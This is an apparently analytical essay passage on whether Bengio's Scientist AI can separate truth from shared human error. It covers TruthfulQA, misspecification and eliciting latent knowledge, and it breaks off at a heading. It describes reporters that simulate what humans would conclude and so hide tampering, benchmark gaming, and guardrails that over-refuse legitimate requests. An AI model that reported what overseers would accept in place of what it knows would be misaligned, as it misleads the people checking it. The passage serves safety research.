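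Human mistakes are harder to handle when they aren't independent, because sources that copy one another often agree and so look accurate. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of the problem by modelling which sources depend on which.

A Bayesian system that learns from text would do the same thing on a vast scale, inferring who is reliable and what is true together. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to weigh sources by reliability, using the details attached to each communication act. But the methods above work on tables in which the same few sources answer the same questions. Someone who posts on a forum only once has no track record, so the system can only judge them as a member of some group, such as people who post there. Its estimates of their reliability will be much rougher than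 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

### TruthfulQA and what came after

The best-known evidence that imitators repeat popular misconceptions comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions test for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

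The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Its answers were truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. One would expect this if bigger models are simply better at reproducing what people write.

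Lin and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3. They produced 437 of the questions by discarding those that its largest version consistently got right, so the 58% is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary questions. To check whether odd wording was confusing the models, they also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on those versions, which makes it much more plausible that misconceptions caused the wrong answers.

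The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reports that larger models now seem to do better on the benchmark, even base models, which have been through only the imitation stage. The paper leaves open whether this is also true of the original version, in which models write out their own answers. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Chat models also scored well above base models of similar general ability, which the paper attributes to the training that follows imitation.

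Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, found both trends in the published scores of 63 base models. Among the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, truthfulness fell almost in step as scores on a reasoning test rose. Among large models from several other families, the two rose together. The trend reversed at sizes ranging from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers curated the training data more carefully, showed no fall at any size. But Amin compared existing models, which usually differ in much besides their training data, so the evidence for curation is only suggestive.

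It is hard to know how much of the improvement on TruthfulQA is real. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points to evidence of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions and answers have leaked into training text. The multiple-choice format is also flawed. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They found that nearly all models did better on the new version, so models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. Yet *Judging by the Cover* reports that a plain statistical model can distinguish true from false answers in the two-answer format using six surface features, such as the number of words and whether the answer opens with a negation.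 The old rule that bigger imitators are less truthful clearly no longer holds, but a high score today is weaker evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Choosing careful speakers

An imitator's answer depends on the text before it, as with the optics textbook and the travel trivia, so developers can change the answer by changing the prompt. If the prompt reads like the start of a water engineer's report, the villagers' 62% no longer affects the answer.

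Prompts did less for GPT-3 than the 58% suggests. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of the model's answers with the truthfulness prompt were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, and changing the prompt made no significant difference to this figure. The prompt seems to have selected more for people who decline to answer than for people who know the answer. A stronger model would presumably gain more, because it can model more careful speakers.

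Further training makes the selection permanent, and the gap between chat models and base models suggests that it works rather well. Asking repeatedly does not seem to be a substitute. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that when answers are hard to check, polling many models, or one model many times, usually doesn't make the answers more truthful, because the models often make the same mistakes.

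So a developer can make an imitator much more truthful, but somebody has to decide who counts as careful, usually the people who choose the data, write the prompts and rate the answers. If the raters come from the village, rewarding the answers they approve of will push the imitator from 62% "safe" towards 100%. A Bayesian system could reach the right answer from the villagers' own words, even with no engineer among them, if it had good estimates of how often they speak up about safe and unsafe wells.

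Both approaches have trouble when even careful speakers are wrong. Until the 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and an imitator prompted to write like a good doctor would have repeated the mistake. To avoid it, a Bayesian system learning from the textbooks of the time would have needed a theory in which a whole profession could be mistaken, and evidence from outside the textbooks to favour that theory.

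## When shared mistakes cannot be told from the truth

When 62 of 100 villagers called the well safe, the visitor could conclude that it wasn't, but only by knowing their habits. They were easygoing people: 95% of them vouch for a safe well, and 60% for an unsafe one. Now suppose that they are cautious instead. If the well is safe, 60% of them say so, and if it isn't, only 5% do. The same 62 assertions and 38 silences then give

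odds = (0.60/0.05)^62 × (0.40/0.95)^38 ≈ e^154 × e^−33 ≈ e^121

or more than 10^52 to one that the well is safe. The villagers' answers haven't changed at all.

A visitor who doesn't know which kind of village this is has four possibilities to consider.

| Villagers | The well | Expected number who say "safe", out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | Safe | 95 |
| Easygoing | Unsafe | 60 |
| Cautious | Safe | 60 |
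| Cautious | Unsafe | 5 |

The answers rule out the top and bottom rows. The two middle rows have the same forecast, so anything the villagers might say is equally probable under both. Suppose the visitor started out 80% sure that the villagers were easygoing, and thought the well equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After 100 answers, the probability that the well is safe is about 0.2, and it is still 0.2 after a million, because it now depends entirely on what the visitor believed about the villagers beforehand.

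### What more text can settle

Asking about more wells would help. Easygoing villagers will vouch for some wells 95% of the time and others 60% of the time, while cautious villagers will vouch for some 60% of the time and others 5%. The visitor can tell from these rates whether the villagers are easygoing or cautious. Methods that estimate how reliable sources are without knowing the correct answers, such as Dawid and Skene's, use patterns like this.

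But 95% and 60% also fit a hostile village, where people vouch for unsafe wells more often than for safe ones. If we swap "safe" and "unsafe" for every well and also swap the two percentages, every forecast stays the same. Likewise, the calculation with three speakers could not determine whether the first speaker's accuracy was 0.9 or 0.1.

A village is much more likely to be right about most wells and wrong together about one kind than to be wrong about everything. Arsenic has no taste and takes years to make people ill. Villagers who judge a well by its taste, and by whether anyone fell sick last week, will vouch for a well with arsenic in it as readily as for a clean one. Something like this happened in Bangladesh, where millions of people drank from tube wells meant to protect them from the germs in surface water. In the 1990s, tests showed that many of these wells contained arsenic.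 Until someone tests the water, "the well is clean" and "the well has arsenic in it and nobody has noticed" both predict that villagers will say the same things.

### Goals and irrationality

A result about preferences makes the problem look worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They split a person into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

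Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer sees only a person's behaviour but knows all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, every possible reward function fits, because some planner would always turn it into the observed behaviour. Somebody who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. If an AI acts on its best guess about what the person wants, its loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

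Occam's razor, the usual way to resolve such problems, prefers the simpler explanation, but simplicity can't reliably distinguish what somebody wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the sign of every reward in the correct pair is reversed, and the planner treats each reward as its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program's length hardly changes. Some absurd pairs also have programs about as short as any that fit the behaviour. One describes a person who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless, and another describes a person whose only goal is to do precisely what they do.

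Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include many details of human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate and why it shifts what they will pay for wine by less. This is the weakest part of the paper. Human behaviour is complicated too, and a realistic account of goals and biases might be the shortest way to describe it, much as the laws of physics are a short way to describe many observations. But the reversed pair remains a problem even if this argument fails.

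The Scientist AI's prior also favours short descriptions, but this won't help the visitor much, because "60% and 5%" takes no more space to write than "95% and 60%".

How far the result carries over to beliefs depends on the question. It carries over almost unchanged to questions about what a particular speaker believes or wants. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about the same kind of inference, point out that nobody observes beliefs directly either. Their example is a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation combines beliefs, aims and mistakes differently, but all predict the same action.

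The analogy is weaker for facts about the world. A person's goal shows only in their behaviour, whereas arsenic also shows in skin lesions and laboratory tests, which a theory that gets the arsenic wrong has to explain away. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they argue that facts constrain one another, so that changing one makes the rest of the theory harder to maintain. That seems right for the shape of the Earth, but it helps less with a dying king's last words, which could have been quite different without contradicting anything else in the record.

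### The principle of charity

In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked on the closely related problem of how an interpreter could come to understand a complete stranger. What the stranger says depends both on what the words mean and on what the stranger believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which is to assume that the stranger is right about most things. Lewis preferred to assume that the stranger believes what a person with that evidence and upbringing ought to believe. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which one treats the other person as rational and works out what they ought to believe. In practice, this leaves room for a lot of irrationality.

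Armstrong and Mindermann reach much the same conclusion by starting from the fact that people constantly judge each other's goals and biases, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity don't determine what those goals and biases are, people must share further assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

In Bayesian terms, charity is a prior over speaker models. It gives more probability to an accuracy of 0.9 than to one of 0.1, and more to cautious villagers than to easygoing ones, because if the villagers are cautious, the 62 who vouched for the well were right. When two speaker models fit the data equally well, this prior determines how probable each answer is. A visitor who is 99% sure that the villagers are cautious will end up 99% sure that the well is safe.

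The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't work out what causes what, however much data it reads, unless it makes causal assumptions or takes actions of its own. A commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to come by, and suggested a form of charity: "humans are usually right about the causal language they use". This is a sensible default, but in 1975 it would have supported the common, mistaken view that stress causes stomach ulcers.

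Davidson's version of charity fails when most people share a mistake, because it favors the majority view. A Bayesian system that relies on it will then repeat a popular misconception, just as an imitator would. Lewis's version does better because it takes into account the evidence the speakers had. People can't taste arsenic, so they would vouch for the well whether or not it contained any, and their assurance is poor evidence about arsenic. But to apply Lewis's version, the system needs the information that arsenic has no taste and that the villagers never tested for it. It also has to detect when people have reasons to say what they don't believe, as the water sellers did.

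### When every theory is wrong

So far, the speaker models the visitor considered have included the true one. Under *misspecification*, none of the theories describes how the data really arose, and the system may become confident instead of staying uncertain.

Suppose the visitor is sure that the villagers are easygoing, so that 95% would call a safe well safe and 60% would call an unsafe well safe. The well is unsafe, but the villagers have become fond of it and 85% vouch for it. The visitor expects either 95% or 60% to say "safe", and 85% fits the first figure better. After 100 villagers, of whom 85 say "safe", the visitor's odds that the well is safe are about 2,600 to one. After 200, with 170 saying "safe", they are almost seven million to one. The visitor's only mistake is using 60% instead of 85% for an unsafe well, but with that mistake, asking more villagers tends to strengthen the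 false conclusion.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general form of this. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the true source of the data, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence is the average amount by which a theory's predictions score worse than the true probabilities would. When the records are utterances, the posterior therefore favors the theory that best predicts what people say, which may be wrong about the water. Sometimes no single theory is closest, and Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an example in which the posterior never settles down.

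Copying is probably the most common way to get a speaker model wrong. Imagine twenty web pages that say the well is safe, all of them copied from a single page. Counted as twenty independent villagers with habits of 95% and 60%, they give

odds = (0.95/0.60)^20 ≈ 9,800

to one that the well is safe. The right figure is 1.6 to one, because only one person ever gave an opinion. In probabilities, the system reports 0.9999 when it should report 0.61. Another twenty copies would raise the odds to 96 million to one.

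A good theory of the web would include copying, which often leaves traces. Twenty pages with the same sentence and spelling mistake are unlikely to be independent. A shared source is much harder to notice when twenty journalists speak to the same press officer but write in their own words.

Misspecification can also occur with data much simpler than the web. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found it in ordinary linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. Their model assumed the same amount of random scatter everywhere, but the scatter in their data varied. As the data grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables.

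They proposed a repair that weakens the evidence:

P(theory | D) ∝ P(D | theory)^w × P(theory)

Ordinary Bayesian inference uses w = 1. A smaller value makes the posterior less confident, and their method learns the value from the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews many repairs of this type. Jewson notes that more data generally doesn't fix the problem, although it does fix a poor prior in simple models.

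An exponent of w = 1/20 would give exactly the right answer for the twenty copied pages, but it would also count twenty independent laboratory tests as one. Using a single exponent for the whole dataset can make the system less confident, but it can't identify which sources copied which.

Wrong models of people cause the same trouble when the aim is to learn their goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that Alice acts rationally apart from some random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to its starting value. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much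 weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

The second model succeeds because somebody knew about procrastination and included it in the model. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that people's behaviour is far more complex than any standard model in this field allows.

Accurate predictions are only weak evidence that a model has the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. They add that a system that has the goal right but the details slightly wrong could easily score lower. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a shopper who likes cold drinks on warm days. A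 model with no information about the weather may fit the sales data well by attributing the preference to something else that varies with temperature.

### What anchors can do

An *anchor* is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's say-so, such as a measurement, a program's output or a checked proof. One anchor can be enough to tell easygoing villagers from cautious ones. Suppose three villagers independently called another well in the village safe, and a laboratory then finds it unsafe. Three easygoing villagers would all make this mistake with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and three cautious ones with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. The evidence favours easygoing villagers by 1,728 to one, so the visitor can now conclude that the first well, which nobody has tested, is unsafe too.

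Measurements and proofs could calibrate a Scientist AI's speaker models in this way. The AI would find the claims they can check, see how often each kind of source gets those claims right, and use that rate to judge the same sources' other claims. The method is powerful, but it assumes that people talk about the unchecked wells the same way they talk about the checked ones. If the tests covered only germs, the villagers' good record would not be evidence that they are right about arsenic.

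Extending reliability estimates from physics to history is much harder, because the writers are usually different people and a good physicist can be a poor historian. Estimates from subjects where claims can be checked will also tend to be too high for subjects where they can't. Physicists are reliable about the melting point of tin partly because anybody can melt some tin and catch a mistake. Where such checks are missing, the AI has no anchors, and the writers had nothing to correct them either.

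If three independent writers agree on a yes-or-no question and each is right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of their answer are 6,859 to one. If each is right 70% of the time, the odds are about 13 to one.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that there is no ground truth for most topics we would like the AI to make predictions about, such as psychology, history, society and what people actually want. Usually there are only communication acts, which often contradict each other. Requiring the system to always give a probability to the claim itself makes it take a position, but adds no evidence about which position is right.

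Anchors do provide some evidence in these subjects. Carbon dating can show that a parchment is three centuries younger than its writer claimed, which is strong evidence that the writer was dishonest. Vote counts can show which commentators forecast elections well, but not whether those commentators are right about *why* people voted as they did. Bengio and colleagues themselves class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that generally one can at best infer how probable they are.

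### A wrong fact in the dataset

Because the system relies so heavily on anchors, an error in one can do a lot of damage. In the easygoing village, for example, someone might enter an unsafe well in the dataset as safe. Of 100 villagers, 62 vouched for this well. Easygoing villagers would have vouched for a safe well 95% of the time, so the system concludes, at odds of about e^50 to one, that the villagers are cautious. It then applies the cautious habits to all the other wells and labels as safe every unsafe well that 60% of the villagers vouch for.

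Other tests, correctly recorded, would contradict this. Because the system treats every record as certain, it couldn't conclude that the first record was a mistake. It would have to attribute the conflict to the speakers or assume something odd about the wells.

Careful wording would avoid part of the problem. If an entry records only that an instrument showed a certain reading, the system can still consider whether the instrument was faulty, which it cannot do if the entry is simply that the water is safe. The example "The Earth orbits the Sun" shows that the designers want to enter at least some conclusions as well as observations.

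The most worrying errors would be those nearly everyone makes. In 1975, a language model picking out widely accepted facts, as the paper plans, could have recorded the stress theory of ulcers as a fact. If the dataset treated that theory as certain, later evidence about bacteria could not have corrected it. The paper's rule of treating published theories as communication acts is safer. For other errors, Bengio and colleagues propose checks that flag suspicious records, but these can help only if the errors look suspicious to somebody.

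### What LawZero can reply

Bengio and colleagues address misspecification by using an enormous class of theories. A theory can be a program of any length, so the class should contain every known scientific model, and certainly one in which web pages copy each other. They require at least one theory in the class to be correct. This is still an assumption, but it is much easier to believe than the assumption that villagers have exactly two habits.

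The trained network may not match the exact posterior, because it relies on the few statements that the Explainer proposes. These must include the claim itself, but they need not include the statement that the page was copied. If the Explainer leaves that statement out, the Predictor may give odds close to 9,800 to one when the exact posterior odds would be near 1.6 to one. The training objective should penalise this error, but nobody yet knows how well that works in practice.

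A large class of theories doesn't break ties, since it contains both the theory with easygoing villagers and the one with cautious villagers. Bengio and colleagues address ties by requiring *informative data*, which means that the records, as they accumulate, must eventually reveal as much about which theory is correct as all observable facts together could. This too is an assumption, and a strong one for a dataset made mostly of human text. It would cover the arsenic if the relevant tests get into the records, but not a minister's private reasons for resigning, because those aren't observable.

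The best reply is that a tie should produce an uncertain answer. Bayes' rule gives that answer automatically if the prior includes both speaker models and doesn't strongly favour either. A visitor with no view about the villagers would say 0.5, which is a better answer than an imitator's "safe" or a confident "unsafe".

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough computation, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. They assume that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask. They compare the Predictor only with the posterior, so the proof doesn't rule out errors when the posterior itself is confident and wrong. They accept that misspecification, too little data or a bad prior can cause this.

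The same limit applies to abstention. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how far to trust its own answers, and could reject a question when the answer was unreliable. In the paper, the corresponding margin measures how far the network's estimate may be from the posterior. If the theories do not account for the copying, the network can correctly estimate the posterior at 0.9999, and so it will not abstain.

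Even where abstention works, it may mean refusing legitimate requests. A guardrail has to distinguish a student asking about a poison from a murderer, but the two may write the same message, and a cautious guardrail would refuse both.

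## Whether "X is true" can come to mean "people would agree that X"

A Bayesian system might treat "the well is safe" as a statement about what people believe, rather than about water as the comparison so far has assumed. The state of the well affects what villagers say only through what they believe, so a variable that tracks their beliefs can account for everything they say. If the system labels that variable "the well is safe", it will report the probability that people would agree the well is safe, and its users will read the number as a fact about the water. The imitation model would then supply the answers, which is what LawZero wants to avoid.

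### The diamond in the vault

AI safety researchers study a closely related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The aim is to get an AI system to report what its own model of the world implies, including about things its trainers can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with a thought experiment.

An AI runs the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly forecast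 that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room.

To make this possible, the trainers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal model into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

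In the easy cases, people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. Then the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the translator doesn't.

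Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if someone can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

They also consider ways to improve the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and the person who operates the vault exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of only three others will conclude that nothing is wrong. If the operator, who knows about the exploit, labels the footage, a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and loses points. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, loses none. If AI assistants then teach people new science and people use it to label harder cases, the reporter can simulate people who have learned that science. Even with better labels, the reporter may still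 be simulating a person, though a more thorough or knowledgeable one.

The same goes for the well. Laboratory tests in the dataset would be evidence against interpreting "the well is safe" as "villagers would agree that the well is safe". But they would fit "people who had tested the water would agree that it is safe" just as well as they fit the literal meaning. For most purposes, it is fine for an AI to report what such people would agree on. This fails when the AI has better information than any investigator, and a guardrail for AI agents more capable than people would have to work in those cases.

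*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into theorems. It considers a system that learns from an evaluator's feedback, and calls an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, then any system that scores as well as possible under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A system trained on those labels may learn which code is correct, or which code the engineer would call correct. The two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

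Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI. Ward is an author of both their paper and LawZero's 2026 paper. The results don't fit the Scientist AI perfectly, because it learns from a fixed dataset and nobody grades its answers. The closest equivalent to an evaluator is whoever decides which records go in as facts. If designers in 1975 had entered the stress theory of ulcers and similar mistakes as facts, then reading "X is true" as "X passed the designers' checks" would have fitted their records better than reading it literally.

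The second theorem also assumes that training doesn't favour any one system over others that do equally well. The Scientist AI doesn't meet this condition because its prior favours short theories, which could make a truthful system either more or less likely.

### Ten speakers and one consensus

An example shows how the ambiguity affects the truth variable, the latent variable named "X is true". Suppose many yes-or-no topics each have a consensus, and the consensus is right on 90% of them. Ten people write about each topic, and each independently repeats the consensus 95% of the time. On one topic, all ten assert X.

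If the variable named "X is true" really tracks the consensus, then whenever the consensus is X, all ten assert X with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Now suppose the variable tracks the truth, and the theory has no separate variable for the consensus. It has to treat the speakers as independent once the truth is given. Each of them asserts a true X with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.86, and all ten do so with probability

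0.86^10 ≈ 0.22

The consensus predicts the text better, by about 0.62 bits per topic when averaged over everything the ten might write. After 100 topics, that favours the consensus meaning by a factor of about 2^62.

This gap can close if a theory has both variables, with the truth influencing the consensus and the consensus influencing the speakers. The table compares the three theories for a prior of one half.

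| What the theory contains | Overall chance that all ten assert X | Odds for "X is true" after they do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a consensus, named "X is true" | 0.30 | 6 trillion to 1 |
| Only the truth, with independent speakers | 0.11 | 77 million to 1 |
| The truth and a separate consensus | 0.30 | 9 to 1 |

The right answer is 9 to 1, because the ten assertions make it practically certain that the consensus is X, and the consensus is right 90% of the time. The theory in the bottom row gives this answer. But the theory in the top row is simpler, and it gives the same probability to anything the ten might write, on this topic or any other.

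Even a system that uses both variables could swap their names, so that "X is true" refers to the consensus and "most people believe X" refers to the fact behind it. All its forecasts of what people write would stay the same, and its theory would be just as short.

A capable system that predicts real text seems unlikely to confuse truth with majority opinion, because people write sentences like "Most people think the Wall is visible from the Moon, but it isn't." To predict such sentences, the system must distinguish the writer's belief about the Wall from the writer's belief about other people. However, the sentence still depends on what its writer believes. Text can show that people who say "X" are expressing their own view of X rather than a view about other people. It is much harder to rule out, from text, that "X is true" means "a well-informed person would say X", which is what a human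 simulator reports.

### What LawZero's design does about it

Bengio and colleagues recognise that wording alone can't fix a statement's meaning. In their mathematics, a theory may connect a variable to the others in any way, whatever the variable is called. To fix the meaning, they rely on a training rule, an argument about compression, and two assumptions.

Under Requirement 4.6, the Explainer must always include the claim itself, so when ten people assert X, the Predictor has to use "X is true" to account for what they said. Bengio and colleagues write that this prevents factual syntax from becoming a way of describing what people say.

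The rule guarantees that a variable with the right name exists, but on its own it could make the problem worse. Suppose the Explainer proposes "X is true" and leaves out "most people believe X". The Predictor can then predict the ten assertions best by using "X is true" for the consensus, since that gives 0.60 and the truth gives 0.22. A well-trained Explainer would probably often propose people's beliefs too, but the rule doesn't require it. Requiring a statement about belief as well seems like an easy improvement. It would remove the pressure to use one variable for both truth and consensus, though the two names could still end up swapped.

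#### Semantic anchoring

Bengio and colleagues make the argument about compression in Remark 4.7, where they call it *semantic anchoring*. They expect the Predictor to learn what a statement means from the many records that the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, deductions, and claims that follow from it or contradict it. A variable with some other, hidden meaning might fit a few of these records, but generally not all of them. A theory with such a variable would also take longer to describe, and would have to make up for this by predicting better.

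The paraphrase and translation checks don't help in the example. People who agree that the well is safe also agree with the same claim reworded or in French, so the consensus passes every such check.

Logic is a better test, because majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose one villager thinks two wells are both safe, a second trusts only the northern well, and a third trusts only the southern one. Most of them call each well safe, but most also deny that both are. A variable that meant "most people agree" would therefore break the rules of logic, and the records would show it. The test does little to rule out "a sensible expert would agree", because a well-informed person with consistent beliefs wouldn't contradict themselves in this way.

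Measurements are the best test where they exist. They can show that consensus sometimes differs from the truth, and that "X is true" then matches the measurement. To extend this to subjects without measurements, the system has to assume that the words keep their meaning there. Under the rival theory, "X is true" refers to the facts where somebody can check them and to informed opinion everywhere else. As Bengio and colleagues point out, this rule takes extra space to describe. But the theory can then leave out how opinion depends on the facts in subjects that nobody can check. Nobody has shown which theory has the shorter description, and the difference may be only a few bits.

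A preference for simplicity doesn't always favour honest answers either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for features a direct translator would have, such as answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can get the same reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is also simpler and faster than translating.

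#### Factual latent dominance

Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the best theories will typically give factual variables a central role in explaining the records. Bengio and colleagues again argue that facts cause beliefs and that one fact can explain many statements.

This is a good argument against a theory that treats each of the ten assertions as a separate event, but a theory with a consensus also explains all ten with a single cause. The consensus theory satisfies the assumption as written, because Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world as factual if it isn't itself a communication act, and "most people believe X" is such a property. So the assumption could be true of a system that explains assertions entirely by what people believe.

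The argument is stronger when the facts reach the text by more than one route. Suppose two societies that have never been in contact each form their own consensus, and each is right 90% of the time. They will agree on 82% of topics. A theory that treats the two consensuses as unrelated predicts agreement on only half, so adding a shared fact improves the prediction by about 0.32 bits per topic. Over thousands of topics, this adds up to overwhelming evidence that something other than opinion shapes both consensuses.

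But that something need not be the truth. People in both societies have the same senses and make some of the same mistakes. Neither can taste arsenic, so both will say a well with arsenic in it is safe. "The water seems fine to human beings" explains their agreement better than "the water is safe" does. The argument works best for facts that people come across in different ways, like the shape of the Earth, which affects navigators, astronomers and satellite engineers differently.

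#### Adequate semantics

Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage* of the statements people care about. This means it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. Any remaining ambiguity should make its answers less certain.

Meeting this modest demand would help a guardrail a great deal. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% probability of harm. For some action, the Predictor's answer would be 10% if "this is harmful" is read as intended, and practically zero if it is read as "people would agree that this is harmful". If the Predictor gives each reading half the weight, its answer is 5%, and the guardrail still blocks the action. The guardrail blocks it as long as the intended reading has more than a tenth of the weight.

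Bayesian weights can become very uneven. If the second reading makes the whole theory ten bits shorter with no loss in fit, the intended reading keeps only about a thousandth of the weight. The estimated harm then falls to 0.01%, and the action is allowed. Coverage therefore requires the intended reading to have nearly as much weight as the second, or more.

Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that existing language models clearly understand language well. They add that this competence doesn't guarantee that a variable refers to what its name suggests, and they rely on semantic anchoring for that. They describe both assumptions as premises that need empirical support and should be tested in any actual system.

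### The critics' case

In the vault example, a human simulator can understand the question "Is the diamond in the room?" very well and still answer it as a person watching the footage would. The difficulty isn't that the AI fails to understand English, since Christiano and colleagues only count a counterexample if the model understands the question.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that researchers who studied eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) had assumed anonymous latent variables, so nobody would know where in the network to look for the AI's beliefs. In the Scientist AI, the latent variables are English statements, and anyone can ask about them. He concluded that the design bypasses the problem "to some extent", but accepted that the network might also have beliefs that no English statement expresses.

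English names make it possible to ask the question, but they don't determine what the answer refers to. The two set-ups still differ, because the reporter's answers in the vault play no part in forecasting the footage, while the named statements in the Scientist AI help to explain the data. A statement with the wrong meaning can therefore make the Scientist AI's predictions worse. This helps whenever the facts leave several kinds of evidence, but it can favor the wrong meaning when all the evidence is of one kind. For example, if every record is a frame of camera footage, "the camera shows a diamond" predicts the records better than "the diamond is there".

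Several AI safety researchers objected more broadly to the version Bengio proposed in 2024. In online discussions, they argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm, and that a posterior over hypotheses doesn't help if people can't read the hypotheses. One asked how anybody could distinguish a system that is rightly confident in an action people don't understand from one that only claims to be confident. Another thought the Bayesian part added little, because training several ordinary networks from different starting points already amounts to drawing a few samples from a posterior.

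A defender of the proposal replied that the system could learn many plausible notions of harm, without having to find the correct one, and reject an action if it would be harmful under any of them. This is close to what semantic coverage later became. The critics answered that one plausible notion is "there is harm whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on". A system that applied this notion would block every plan too clever for people to understand, so it would be safe but useless for the tasks where people most want help. A system that ignored unlikely notions of harm could do more, but then somebody would have to be sure that the correct notion wasn't among those it ignored.

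The 2026 paper partly answers these objections. Its explanations are English statements that people can inspect, and its training should penalize an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. Wiblin's introduction to the 2026 interview still noted that critics doubted the approach would be so technically solid in practice. Their doubt is reasonable when it comes to the meaning of the truth variable, because an explanation such as "the water is safe, so the villagers call it safe" is consistent whether "safe" refers to the water or to what informed people think of it.

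### Withholding knowledge without lying

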